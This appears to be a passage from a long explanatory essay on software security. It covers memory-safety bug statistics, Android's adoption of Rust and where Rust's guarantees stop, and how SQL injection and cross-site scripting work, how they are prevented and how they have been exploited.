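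Direct tests of the tools support Microsoft's conclusion better. Hassler and colleagues tried five static analyzers and 13 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs, on a set of known flaws in C and C++ programs. Together, the tools missed most of the flaws. Imtiaz and Williams found that a commercial analyzer had possibly flagged only 15 of the 592 Linux flaws for which they had patches. Neither test shows how many errors developers had removed with such tools before release, but both suggest that the tools miss many.

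The share also doesn't measure how safe a product's users are. According to Miller, exploitation became more expensive and broad attacks on Microsoft's systems software became uncommon during the years when Microsoft's figure stayed near 70 percent. He credited mitigations and sandboxes, which limit the damage from a break-in by confining code to compartments with few privileges. But Ian Beer, a security researcher at Google, argued in a 2018 talk that "given sufficient bug density, security design is irrelevant". Both claims are about how many usable flaws an attacker can find and what it costs to use them, neither of which a percentage measures.

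The share is more useful for estimating how much a single remedy could achieve. Chromium had relied heavily on sandboxes, but each one needs its own process, and more processes use more of a device's resources, especially on phones. The project concluded that it was reaching the limits of this approach. If 70 percent of Chromium's severe bugs are memory errors, a language that rules out such errors could have prevented up to that share. This is a good reason to write new code in such a language, though the old code would keep its flaws.

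### Whether the figure still holds

The most recent official figure for Microsoft is lower. Joint NSA and CISA advice on memory-safe languages, published in June 2025, put memory errors at 70 percent of Microsoft's CVEs in 2016 and about 50 percent since, as reported by ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* (2025) and CPO Magazine. It is unclear which years and products the lower figure covers. Neither Microsoft nor Chromium appears to have published a newer breakdown of its own.

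The fall to 50 percent could easily be due to a rise in the total number of vulnerabilities. BeyondTrust's *Microsoft Vulnerabilities Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 540 Microsoft vulnerabilities for ten years ago and 1,273 for 2025. It attributes most of the increase to Microsoft's wider range of products, and some of it to more searching. If we apply the two percentages to these totals, memory errors rose from about 380 a year to nearly 640. This is a rough calculation, since the figures come from different sources and may not cover the same products. Still, it shows that the drop from 70 to 50 percent is no evidence that Microsoft has fewer memory errors.

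Microsoft is also a poor test of what happens when a company keeps using the same programming language, because by 2019 many of its teams were already writing new features in memory-safe languages such as C#. The share of Android vulnerabilities that were memory-safety errors fell much further, from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024 according to CPO Magazine, after Google moved much of its development to Rust and Java.

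There is good evidence that memory errors are still common in software that remains in C and C++, but I have found no recent count of their share of serious vulnerabilities. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) searched more than 4,000 open-source C and C++ projects with a small AI model and conventional analysis tools. They confirmed 187 new memory-safety flaws and rated 160 of them high or critical, assuming the worst case for each. They call memory errors the largest class of serious vulnerabilities in such code, but they take this claim from earlier work. They searched only for memory-safety flaws, so their results cannot confirm the ranking or give a percentage.

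Searches like this one will also make future percentages harder to interpret. If all 187 flaws receive CVEs, they will raise the memory-safety share, whereas a search only for missing passwords would lower it. The number of reports is also growing. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) describes a steady climb over several years and predicts larger monthly releases for some time. I still expect memory errors to be the largest group of severe flaws in a big C or C++ product that handles untrusted data, but I would not rely on the 70 percent figure for any particular product in 2026.

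## Android's move to Rust and the slower move elsewhere

Android, Google's operating system for phones, provides the best evidence so far of what happens to memory errors when a large product moves away from C and C++. Around 2019 its developers began to prioritize memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old code in place. They already used Java and Kotlin for apps and higher-level services, and they adopted Rust for the lower levels, where a program needs direct control over memory and hardware.

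### How Rust prevents memory errors

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, for example because a function ends, the program frees the memory automatically. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but a reference may not outlive the value it points to. If a reference can change the value, no other reference to that value may be in use at the same time. The compiler checks these rules before the program runs and rejects any program that breaks them.

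In the use-after-free attack, C++ lets one part of the browser free a button while another part still has a pointer to it. In Rust that pointer would normally be a reference, and the compiler would reject code that could free the button while the reference was still in use. The programmer has to choose another design, such as giving the button a number and looking it up each time, or freeing it only when no part of the browser still needs it. Having to redesign code like this is one reason Rust takes time to learn.

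The rule about changes prevents a less obvious error. When a list grows, the program may have to move its contents to a larger piece of memory, and any existing pointer to an item then points to freed memory. Adding an item changes the list, so a Rust program cannot add one while it holds a reference to an item already in the list.

Java also prevents use-after-free, but it relies on a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees only memory the program can no longer reach. The collector uses extra time and memory, which makes Java a poor fit for drivers and operating-system kernels. Rust instead prevents use-after-free mostly through checks during compilation.

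Preventing a buffer overflow usually requires a check while the program runs, because the length of an input isn't known at compile time. Rust code typically handles a buffer as a slice, which combines an address with a length. The program checks each index against that length, as Hoare's ALGOL programs did, and stops if the index is out of range.

Some necessary work doesn't fit these rules. A driver may have to write to a fixed hardware address, or a program may have to call a C library, whose code the compiler cannot check. Programmers put such operations in blocks marked "unsafe", where they can follow raw pointers and call foreign functions but must make sure themselves that the memory accesses are valid. Most of Rust's other checks still apply inside these blocks. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they contain about 4 percent of Android's Rust code.

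*Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (Rao, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice of wrapping unsafe code in functions that other programmers can call safely. Parts of Rust's own standard library work this way, according to *Exploit Mitigations*, a chapter of the Rust compiler's manual. A mistake in a wrapper can let a program corrupt memory even if the program's own code contains no unsafe block.

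### Android's counts

A 2024 Google post reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. The usual count of these flaws for 2019 is 223. For 2024, Google had counted 27 by September and projected 36 for the full year. Dividing each year's count by its percentage gives the total number of vulnerabilities, and subtracting the count from that total gives the number of other flaws.

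| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities | 223 | about 36 |
| Share of all vulnerabilities | 76% | 24% |
| All vulnerabilities (calculated) | about 293 | about 150 |
| Other vulnerabilities (calculated) | about 70 | about 114 |

Most of the fall in the share therefore reflects a real fall in memory errors. If there had still been 223 of them in 2024, the rise in other flaws would have lowered the share only to 66 percent. Researchers are unlikely to have stopped searching Android, since they found more flaws of other kinds, although some may have started looking for different mistakes. The count of memory errors did rise slightly in 2023, when Google received an unusually high number of reports.

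Other vulnerabilities rose by about 60 percent, which is not surprising, since Android grew during those years and Rust does not stop a programmer from forgetting a permission check. The fall in memory errors was much larger, so the total roughly halved. Memory errors also tend to be more dangerous, so the risk to users probably fell by more than half.

In 2025, memory errors fell below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, Vander Stoep reported that November. This is weaker evidence of improvement than the earlier fall, because even if memory errors had stayed at 36, the share would have dropped below 20 percent if other flaws had risen from 114 to just over 144.

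### Why the count fell while the old code stayed

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. If flaws were spread evenly through that code, the count should have changed much less. Google's explanation is that most flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code.

In the simplest model, a flaw is equally likely to be found and fixed in any month, however old it is. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution. With a mean lifetime of L years, the fraction of flaws remaining after t years is e^(−t/L), so the density of flaws in unchanged code falls by a factor of e^(t/L). In Android and Chromium, L is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code should have e^2, or 7.4, times fewer flaws per line than new code. If L is about 4.1 years, the factor is 3.4. Half the flaws are gone after about 0.69L years, or 1.7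 years in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

A small change in L makes a large difference over a decade. In the earlier made-up program, which had 1,000 overflows with a mean lifetime of about ten years, about 350 were left after a decade without new ones. With a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, 18 would be left.

The mean of 4.1 years comes from Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* They collected 5,914 CVEs from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++ and identified the change that fixed each one. They estimated when each flaw had entered the code by taking a weighted average of the dates when developers had last edited the lines in and around the fix. They tested the method on 1,171 CVEs whose origins other people had already traced. The average estimated lifetime was only 117 days too long, but single estimates were often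 wrong by years, so the method is good enough only for averages over many flaws.

The mean lifetime of a flaw was 1,501 days, with project means ranging from 758 days in Chromium to 3,169 in Tcpdump, a program that records network traffic. An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, which covered 98 percent of the data. Beyond that it predicted too many old flaws, because no flaw can be older than the code it is in. Within the three largest projects, memory errors did not last significantly longer or shorter than other kinds. The lifetimes of Linux memory errors did not visibly drop after developers adopted modern fuzzers around 2016.

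Lifetimes were getting longer, by about 43 days a year on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that developers were still adding flaws at least about as fast as they fixed them than that they were adding few new ones. Lifetimes would also lengthen if developers added few new flaws, because the ones they fixed would increasingly be old, but then the distribution should have shown fewer young flaws. Instead it kept its exponential form and stretched. If they are right, decades of patching had not depleted the flaws in these projects, and a lasting decline would require developers to add fewer.

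The lifetime data covers only flaws that somebody found and fixed, which is its main weakness. Suppose new code contains 100 flaws, and current methods can never find half of them. If the other half have a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, about 57 flaws remain after five years, so the density has fallen by a factor of less than two instead of 7.4. A better search method would then find many more flaws in old code than the model predicts. This is a practical concern because AI models can now find flaws such as a use-after-free in Linux that, according to Hackaday, dates back to version 4.4, from 2016.

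Google also simulated a gradual move to memory-safe languages. The simulation assumed that the code base doubles every six years, vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, and new code shifts to safe languages over ten years, slowly at first and fastest in the middle. By the end there is more unsafe code than at the start, but most of it is old, and the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities has dropped sharply. Google based these assumptions on its own projects, including Android, so the similar decline in Android is not an independent test of the model.

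Android's count fell by a factor of 6.2 in five years, which is more than the model can easily explain. With a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, the count would have fallen by a factor of 7.4 if Google had stopped writing unsafe code completely in 2019. But Google's developers added far more C++ than Rust to Android until 2022, and about as much C++ as Rust in 2024. Other things must have helped. Google mentions its parallel work on making the remaining unsafe code safer, and 2019 may also have been an unusually bad year. Rust and the other safe languages probably account for much of the decline, but not all of it.

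### Is Rust a thousand times safer?

Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. That is about a 5,000-fold difference, which he describes as a reduction of more than 1,000-fold.

A single flaw is a very small sample. If flaws occur independently, finding one gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.025 to 5.6 for the expected number. The density in Rust could then be between 0.005 and 1.1 flaws per million lines, and the reduction between about 900-fold and 200,000-fold. So chance is unlikely to have exaggerated the claimed 1,000-fold reduction by much, as long as the two densities measure the same thing.

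They probably don't. Even if Android had only 5 million lines of C and C++, as much as it has of Rust and almost certainly too low an estimate, a rate of 1,000 per million lines would mean that code had contained 5,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities. That is more than 20 years' worth at the 2019 rate. The historical figure may include flaws that never appeared in Android's public counts, or it may come from unusually bad code. Vander Stoep doesn't explain how Google arrived at it. If the comparable figure were 100 per million, the best estimate of the reduction would be 500-fold and the low end of the range about 90-fold.

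The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If the code is 1.5 years old on average and flaws last an average of 2.5 years, people should have found about 45 percent of them by now. Correcting for this would roughly double Rust's flaw density, which is a small change compared with the several-hundredfold difference in density.

Simple comparisons of public CVE counts are biased in the other direction and can make Rust look worse than it is. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) argues that people treat potential memory errors differently in the two languages, especially in libraries. If a C function corrupts memory because a program passes it the wrong length, people usually blame that program. A Rust function with a safe interface is itself at fault if any safe code could make it corrupt memory, even if no real program does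 so. RustSec's *memory exposure*, a list of security advisories for Rust packages, includes such notices, labelled "unsoundness".

The low density in unsafe blocks is perhaps more impressive than the overall ratio. Four percent of 5 million lines is 200,000 lines, which would contain about 200 vulnerabilities if they were as error-prone as Google's historical C and C++. Even if the historical figure is ten times too high and only half the flaws have been found, about ten should have turned up, but only one did. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe code benefits from extra review and from being confined to small sections that programmers can check separately. A reduction in vulnerability density of at least tens of times seems well supported, and hundreds of times is plausible.

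### Where the guarantee stops

The one flaw in Android's count, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading AVIF images. Google fixed it before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on devices with Android's usual memory allocator, Scudo, which puts inaccessible pages around large blocks of memory. The overflow ran into one of these pages and crashed the program, so an older kind of mitigation was useful even in Rust.

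*Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) describes several flaws that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found with an AI-powered scanner. Some let a program written entirely in safe Rust trigger undefined behavior, meaning the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. Bae traces the flaws to unsafe code that relied on something it should not have.

Some of the library's unsafe code assumed that other code would not panic, Rust's term for stopping on an error. For example, a sorting function might temporarily hold two copies of the same item while it calls the user's comparison function. If the comparison panics then, the cleanup code may free the item twice. Other unsafe code assumed that users had implemented their part of an interface correctly. A list might report that it has ten items and then supply twelve, which overflows a buffer made for ten.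 Both examples are invented. In the remaining pattern, unsafe code relied on the underlying system to behave correctly.

Bae had found errors of this sort before, as one of the developers of Rudra, a tool that, according to Georgia Tech, searched 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs. Two were in the standard library, which matters most because nearly every Rust program depends on it. Cook et al. describe an open project to prove that the standard library is free of undefined behavior, but the library has about 34,000 functions and a new version comes out every six weeks.

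The Rust compiler can also have bugs. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) explains a newly reported error that lets safe code read freed memory. The Rust project considers it a high priority, though a programmer would have to write malicious code to exploit it.

Older memory-safe languages also depend on trusted code underneath. Java4Shell, a vulnerability published in November 2026, is a heap overflow in hand-tuned machine code that the OpenJDK runtime uses to decode text. According to Hackaday, a malformed input makes the decoder write 62 bytes past the end of a buffer, and the researchers who found the flaw ran their own code on affected servers. Those servers could have been vulnerable even if their programmers had followed every rule of Java. However, one fix to the runtime protects every program that uses it once operators install the update, while an overflow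 in a C program needs its own patch.

Rust also prevents some other kinds of error, such as two parts of a program changing the same data at once, but it leaves many kinds of flaw to the programmer. In 2025 the Linux distribution Ubuntu replaced its basic C command-line tools with a Rust version called uutils. Arthur's *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary* reports that an audit led to 44 CVEs in April 2026, none of which the compiler's borrowing checks had caught. The auditors found no buffer overflows or use-after-free errors. According to corrode, the largest group of flaws involved programs that check a file path and then use it in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker can replace the path with a link to another file, such as one that only the administrator may change. Because of these flaws, Ubuntu kept the old C versions of the commands for copying, moving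 and deleting files in its next long-term release.

### Linux, Windows and Chromium

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, told a Rust conference in 2026 that his team was issuing about 13 CVEs a day. According to SoylentNews's account of the talk, he estimated from experience that Rust would eliminate 60 percent of the kernel's bugs. That figure isn't comparable with the shares in the previous section, because his examples included forgotten locks and unchecked error values as well as memory errors. He also said that one of the first Rust components in the kernel, which draws a QR code after a crash, had a memory bug because it never checked the size of a buffer.

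Kroah-Hartman does not want people to rewrite existing kernel code unless they maintain it themselves. He expects more and more new drivers and subsystems to use Rust, according to Root.cz's *Rust zachrání Linux před umělou inteligencí, říká Greg Kroah-Hartman*. The first Android kernel to support Rust, version 6.12, included only one production driver written in Rust. The kernel is so large that most of its code will probably still be in C for many years.

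Microsoft made Rust a first-tier language for its own developers in September 2026, alongside C++, C# and TypeScript, according to the French trade article *Microsoft élève Rust au rang de langage de premier plan*. The company is rewriting parts of the Windows kernel, graphics drivers and system services, but does not plan to replace decades of C and C++ code all at once. The article also reports that Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++, objects that memory safety really depends on programmers' skill. Skill surely helps, but Miller specialized in memory errors and still introduced one into the Windows kernel.

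Chromium's developers have replaced the code that reads PNG images, web fonts and the data format JSON with Rust versions. These components are sensible ones to start with because they process files from any website a user visits, and each is small enough to replace separately.

### What slows the move

The US government has recommended memory-safe languages since 2022, starting with advice from the NSA. A later White House report, quoted in Fastly's *Your secure-by-design future is available today*, argued that manufacturers could use them to "prevent entire classes of vulnerabilities". CISA has also asked software makers to publish roadmaps for adopting them. But this is only guidance, so a company that ignores it can generally keep selling its products.

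New code may take less work to develop in Rust than in C++. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes to Android needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Google's developers also withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same people work in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but they did not choose the language for each task at random. Some C++ changes may have been harder because they involved old code.

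Adopting Rust is hardest at the beginning, when programmers have to learn the language and a team with a working C++ product has to make the two languages work together. Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 to improve how Rust and C++ work together, and it also develops tools for this. Errors can occur where Rust meets another language, because the Rust compiler can't check that the foreign code follows Rust's rules. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* found 46 instances of undefined or undesired behavior in 37 libraries that call code in other languages.

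Automatic translation could reduce the cost of replacing old code. DARPA's TRACTOR program aims to translate C into Rust, and Microsoft is funding research on doing this with language models. But a C program usually doesn't record which part of it owns a piece of memory or how long a buffer is, so a translator has to work this out from how the program behaves. A line-by-line translation produces Rust full of raw pointers and unsafe blocks, with the original overflows still in it.

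Fastly recommends WebAssembly for code that nobody will rewrite or translate. This format runs each program in its own sandbox, but an overflow can still corrupt the program's own data. Fastly sells a platform based on this technique, so it has an interest in promoting it.

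## SQL injection and cross-site scripting

A web application can be free of memory errors and still give a stranger its whole database. In SQL injection and cross-site scripting, the program joins its own instructions and a stranger's text into one string, then passes the string to another program that reads it as instructions. The reader is a database in SQL injection and a visitor's browser in cross-site scripting. It has no record of who wrote which characters, so it runs the stranger's instructions along with the programmer's. (Prompt injection, an attack on AI language models, relies on a similar confusion.)

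### One query written two ways

Suppose a clinic's website lets patients look up their appointments by surname. The program takes the beginning of a database command, adds whatever the visitor typed, and closes the quotation mark. For a patient called Smith, the database receives this:

`SELECT date FROM visits WHERE name = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends, but visitors can type quotation marks too. If somebody enters `Smith' OR 'a'='a`, the command becomes:

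`SELECT date FROM visits WHERE name = 'Smith' OR 'a'='a'`

The name now ends after "Smith", and the database reads the rest as another condition. Since the letter a always equals itself, every row meets the condition and the site lists everyone's appointments. On some systems an attacker can also add a second command that changes or deletes data. A patient named O'Brien would trigger the same bug by accident, because the database would read the name as "O" and report an error at "Brien".

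In a parameterized query, the programmer writes the command with a placeholder:

`SELECT date FROM visits WHERE name = ?`

The program sends the surname separately. The database first parses the command, which fetches the dates from all rows where the name equals one value. It fills in the value after the command's structure is fixed, so the attacker cannot add a condition. If the attacker enters the same text as before, the database looks for a patient whose surname is those 16 characters, quotation marks included, and finds nobody.

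Placeholders can stand only for values, so if visitors can choose which column a list is sorted by, the programmer has to check their choice against a fixed set of column names. Some database libraries merely imitate parameterized queries. They escape the value (rewrite any characters with a special meaning) and paste it into the command themselves, so the protection depends on how well the library escapes values.

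The first public description of SQL injection, *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), already included a case where escaping failed. It appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* under a pseudonym that belongs to Jeff Forristal, according to eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013). One of the Microsoft web technologies he examined escaped quotation marks by doubling each one a visitor typed, which tells the database to treat it as an ordinary character. But numbers in SQL need no quotation marks, so an attacker asked for a phone number could type the number followed by a new command, without using any character that would be escaped. Another Microsoft technology, ASP, didn't escape quotation marks at all.

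Forristal compared fitting an attack into a complicated query to writing a buffer overflow. He suggested several ways to check and escape input, but he preferred to keep raw SQL out of web applications and pass the visitor's text as parameters to procedures stored on the database server. According to Forristal, a colleague had reported the issue to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem.

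### One page, several contexts

In cross-site scripting, the attacker's text ends up in a page that someone else opens. The text may come from a comment the site has stored, or from a link that sends it to the site, which then repeats it in the page. If the victim's browser reads part of the text as a script, it runs the script with the site's privileges. The script can then read what the victim sees and send requests as the victim.

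The standard early warning about cross-site scripting is CERT/CC's *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000). CERT/CC, the emergency center that DARPA had funded after the Morris worm, published it jointly with four US government bodies on February 2 of that year. Two days later, Hollebeek (2000), in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, complained about inaccurate press reports and listed the misconceptions, starting with the idea that this was "a single bug or problem". Every site that built pages from visitors' text could have its own version of the mistake.

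CERT/CC advised web developers to check inserted text for special characters such as "<" (quoted in Webster, 2000, *CERT.org*). This is difficult because different characters are special in different parts of a page.

| Where the site puts the text | How an attacker can turn it into code | What the site has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | "<" begins a tag, which can load a script | Replace "<" and "&" with harmless codes |
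| A quoted attribute of a tag | A quotation mark ends the attribute, and another can begin | Replace quotation marks as well |
| The address of a link | An address that begins with "javascript:" runs code when somebody clicks | Allow only expected kinds of address, such as "https:" |
| A string inside a script | A quotation mark or line break ends the string | Use the escaping rules of JavaScript |

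Suppose a site lets users add a link to their profile and escapes the address as if it were ordinary text. An address beginning with "javascript:" can consist entirely of characters that are harmless in ordinary text, so escaping can leave it unchanged. The programmer remembered to escape the input but used the wrong rule.

Contexts can also be nested. A button's tag may have an attribute containing JavaScript that includes the user's name. If the site replaces a quotation mark in the name with its HTML code, the browser turns the code back into a quotation mark when it reads the attribute. It then passes the result to the JavaScript interpreter, where the quotation mark ends the string. The programmer has to escape the name for JavaScript first and then for HTML. A large application can insert text in thousands of places, and a mistake in any one of them can let an attacker run a script.

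A server can't prevent cross-site scripting with a parameterized query, because it sends the page as a single stream. CERT/CC's *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers* explains that web pages contain both text and markup, which the browser interprets. A script already running in the browser does have something close to a parameter. It can set the text of an element, which the browser displays without looking for tags. But programmers often use a related function that does interpret tags, for example to show bold type or links.

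Some sites also let users format their comments, so they can't escape every tag. They need a sanitizer, a program that removes dangerous markup and keeps the rest. If the sanitizer and the browser parse malformed markup differently, an attacker can write a comment that passes the sanitizer but runs as a script in the browser.

### From available to default

Parameterized queries are older than the public description of SQL injection. ODBC, a common interface to databases, supported them from 1992, and Java included them in 1997. They were originally useful for speed, since a database can parse a command once and run it with many values. Automatic escaping of web pages came after the CERT/CC advisory.

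| Remedy | Available | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Parameterized queries | 1992 in ODBC, 1997 in Java | In the mid-2000s, web frameworks such as Rails and Django began to build most queries from separate values |
| Escaping of page output | In the 1990s, as functions that programmers had to call | 2008 in Django, 2010 in Rails |
| Trusted Types, a check in the browser | 2020 in Chrome | Each site still has to switch it on |

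The programming language PHP, which runs a large part of the web, shows how long an unsafe interface can stay in use. Its original functions for the MySQL database did not support parameterized queries. In 2004, PHP 5 added functions that did, but the old ones remained until PHP 7 removed them at the end of 2015. During those eleven years, a programmer who followed an old tutorial got a site that worked but was vulnerable to SQL injection. Even now, nothing in PHP stops a programmer from pasting a visitor's text into a command and sending it through the new functions.

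### What the rankings measure

MITRE's ranking has included both classes since 2009, according to a mailing-list post signed Joe. MITRE originally listed them as "Failure to Preserve SQL Query Structure" and "Failure to Preserve Web Page Structure", which describe the mistake better than the present names. SQL injection was sixth in 2019, in a list reproduced by Security Magazine. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024) shows it third in both 2023 and 2024, while cross-site scripting rose from second to first. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), cross-site scripting is first and SQL injection is second.

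SQL injection's latest rise is probably due in part to a change in how MITRE groups weaknesses. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), earlier editions counted many specialized weaknesses under broader ones, and the 2025 edition stopped doing this. Stack and heap overflows now rank separately, at 14th and 16th, while the broader out-of-bounds write fell from second to fifth, so SQL injection could have moved up even if nobody had written or found any more flaws.

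In MITRE's data, the number of CVEs linked to cross-site scripting rose by over 3,000 in a year, and the number linked to SQL injection rose by almost 1,000. MITRE attributes these increases partly to the general growth in CVEs and to missing classifications in the previous year's data.

MITRE scores a weakness by rescaling its number of CVEs and its average severity to run from 0 to 1, then multiplying the two together and by 100. A weakness with twice the rescaled count and half the rescaled severity of another therefore gets the same score. Each CVE counts once, whether it affects an add-on with 200 users or a product that holds the records of millions of people. Many web applications are missing from the data because a company that writes a site for its own use normally fixes a flaw without requesting a CVE.

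OWASP, a non-profit web security community, uses a measure that covers such applications better. Its *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on results for over 2.8 million applications, contributed by testing companies and other donors. OWASP counts the applications in which testers found a weakness at least once, and ignores how often it occurs within each. It chooses eight of the ten categories from these data. It chooses the other two from a survey of practitioners, because automated tests miss some newer risks.

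Injection ranked first on OWASP's list in 2017, as Splunk notes, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. It fell even though OWASP (2021) broadened the category in 2021 by merging cross-site scripting into it. But a category can fall in rank because others grow, and misconfiguration rose from fifth to second between 2021 and 2025. OWASP also describes cross-site scripting as frequent with low impact and SQL injection as rare with high impact, so a single rank covers two very different problems.

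Professional website testers give a similar account of the decline. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) points out that almost nobody now develops an application entirely from scratch, and that frameworks usually handle data storage and page output. In the testers' experience, this has made both flaws less common. But customers who pay for security tests are probably more careful than the average website owner.

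Cross-site scripting also remains common in the open-source packages that programmers use to build new applications. In 2025 it was the most frequent class of vulnerability in GitHub's reviewed advisories on these packages for the third year in a row, with 672 cases among 4,101 advisories, according to @IT's *もう「CVSSで重大→修正急務」は限界 「即対応」脆弱性を9割減らすGitHub推奨の優先順位付け基準* (2026). The two rankings are compatible because a smaller share of well-maintained sites may have these flaws while researchers report more of them across all published software.

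### MOVEit and later attacks

The 2025 MITRE list links only four known exploited vulnerabilities to SQL injection and seven to cross-site scripting. These counts are a poor measure of the damage, because attackers can use a single SQL injection flaw to steal from thousands of organizations.

In late May 2023, a criminal group called Cl0p began exploiting a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a product that companies and governments use to exchange large files. The flaw let the attackers get into the product's database without an account. They then installed a backdoor on the server and copied the files stored there. Progress Software, the maker, released a fix within days, but Cl0p had already attacked many customers over a US holiday weekend. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organizations and over 90 million people. Many of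 these people had never heard of MOVEit, because their data was with a payroll company or pension administrator that used it.

MOVEit was built on Microsoft's .NET, which has supported parameterized queries since its release in 2002. In March 2024, CISA and the FBI cited the MOVEit attacks in a joint alert, asking the heads of software companies to have their code reviewed for SQL injection and to use parameterized queries throughout. They issued a similar alert on cross-site scripting in September, but companies were not required to follow either one.

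Attackers were still finding such flaws in 2026. On August 22 and 23, somebody used SQL injection to copy a database from Qbusoft, a Polish company whose software manages patient records, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit SQL injection flaw to steal patient data* (2026). One of its customers, an addiction treatment center, told patients that the thief had taken the personal data of everyone treated at its day unit since July 2024. The names and national identity numbers were encrypted, but Qbusoft advised the center to assume that the thief could easily decrypt them. Qbusoft noticed the attack only on the night of September 8 and removed the flaw the same day, so the repair was evidently not difficult.

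A flaw in Sangoma Switchvox, a phone system for small and medium-sized businesses, let attackers send database commands without logging in. Help Net Security's *Exploitation of Sangoma Switchvox flaw is underway (CVE-2026-9586)* (2026) reports that researchers found the flaw in April and the maker fixed it in July. On August 30, decoy systems recorded an attacker using the flaw to take control of the machines. About 4,000 Switchvox systems were reachable from the internet at the time.

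Larger suppliers were affected too. The Hacker News' *Arista Warns of Critical VeloCloud SQL Injection Zero-Day Exploited in Attacks* (2026) describes a flaw in a network-management product that gave any logged-in user full operator powers. Japan's national incident-response center linked recent data leaks partly to an SQL injection flaw in the data-analysis tool Metabase, according to The Hacker News' *Japan Sees Sharp Rise in Web Data Leaks Amid Mobile API Abuse* (2026).

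### Safe interfaces at Google

Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, argued in his 2014 article *Securing the Tangled Web* that training and code review could not keep cross-site scripting out of large applications. Programmers insert text in too many places, and they must make the right decision in each one. Google instead changed the interfaces so that code with the mistake would usually fail to compile.

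The method relies on types, the labels a compiler uses to track what kind of value a variable holds. Ordinary text has the type "string". Google's libraries added another type for HTML that is safe to put in a page. Only a small set of functions can create a value of this type, and they either escape their input or sanitize it. The functions that write to a page accept only the safe type. If a programmer passes a visitor's comment directly to one of them, the compiler reports an error.

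The same idea works for SQL. A query function can be designed to accept only text that the programmer wrote in the source code, and the compiler can check this. A visitor's input doesn't exist when the compiler runs, so it can't become part of the command, and the programmer has to pass it as a parameter.

For most pages, programmers can write a template with gaps for the data instead of creating safe values by hand. A contextual auto-escaping system parses the template to find whether each gap is in ordinary text, an attribute, a URL or a script. It then applies the escaping rule for that context, or several rules in the right order if contexts are nested, so programmers don't have to choose the rules themselves, which is the decision they most often get wrong.

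Some programs still need an exception, for example because they receive HTML from another trusted system. Google provides special conversion functions for these cases, and its security engineers review their use. Like Rust's unsafe blocks, these functions confine the risky operations to a few places that people can find and check.

Trusted Types extends the method to the browser. When a site switches it on, the browser functions that can turn text into code reject ordinary strings and accept only special objects, which the site creates through a few functions of its own. A reviewer can then check those few functions instead of searching the entire application. The protection depends on what those functions do, and one that labels every input as safe provides none. Trusted Types also can't stop a script that the server has pasted into the page, because the browser receives it as part of the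 site's own markup.

Kern and his colleagues reported that injection flaws became rare in applications that used these interfaces. This is Google's account of its own software, but there is good reason to believe it, because programmers who use the interfaces can no longer introduce the flaw by forgetting a step. Google also had advantages that few others have, such as keeping most of its code in one shared repository, which lets a small team change an interface and then correct every other team's code that uses it.

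### Plugins, small vendors and old applications

Unlike Rust and many hardware protections, a parameterized query doesn't require a new language or a faster computer, and in new code it takes about as much typing as the unsafe version. So the effort or expense of the fix can't explain why people still write SQL injection flaws.

A better explanation is that the unsafe version also works. A site that pastes user input directly into its SQL queries behaves correctly in every ordinary test, except when the input contains an apostrophe, as in the name O'Brien. A programmer who has never heard of SQL injection will get no warning unless the framework or compiler gives one, so this kind of vulnerability tends to survive wherever programmers work without tools that warn them.

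WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, provides functions that prepare queries and escape output, but plugin developers have to call the right one each time. Its maintainers cannot start escaping all output automatically, because many plugins print markup on purpose and visitors would see the tags instead of the formatted page. Google can correct the affected code itself when it changes an interface, but WordPress would have to persuade the developers of tens of thousands of plugins to update them, and some of those developers are volunteers who have moved on to other projects.

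Small vendors may have no security team to insist on a safe framework. A clinic buying software for patient records can compare prices and features, but it can't easily see how the program builds its queries. The patients, whose data could be stolen, have even less influence over which software the clinic buys.

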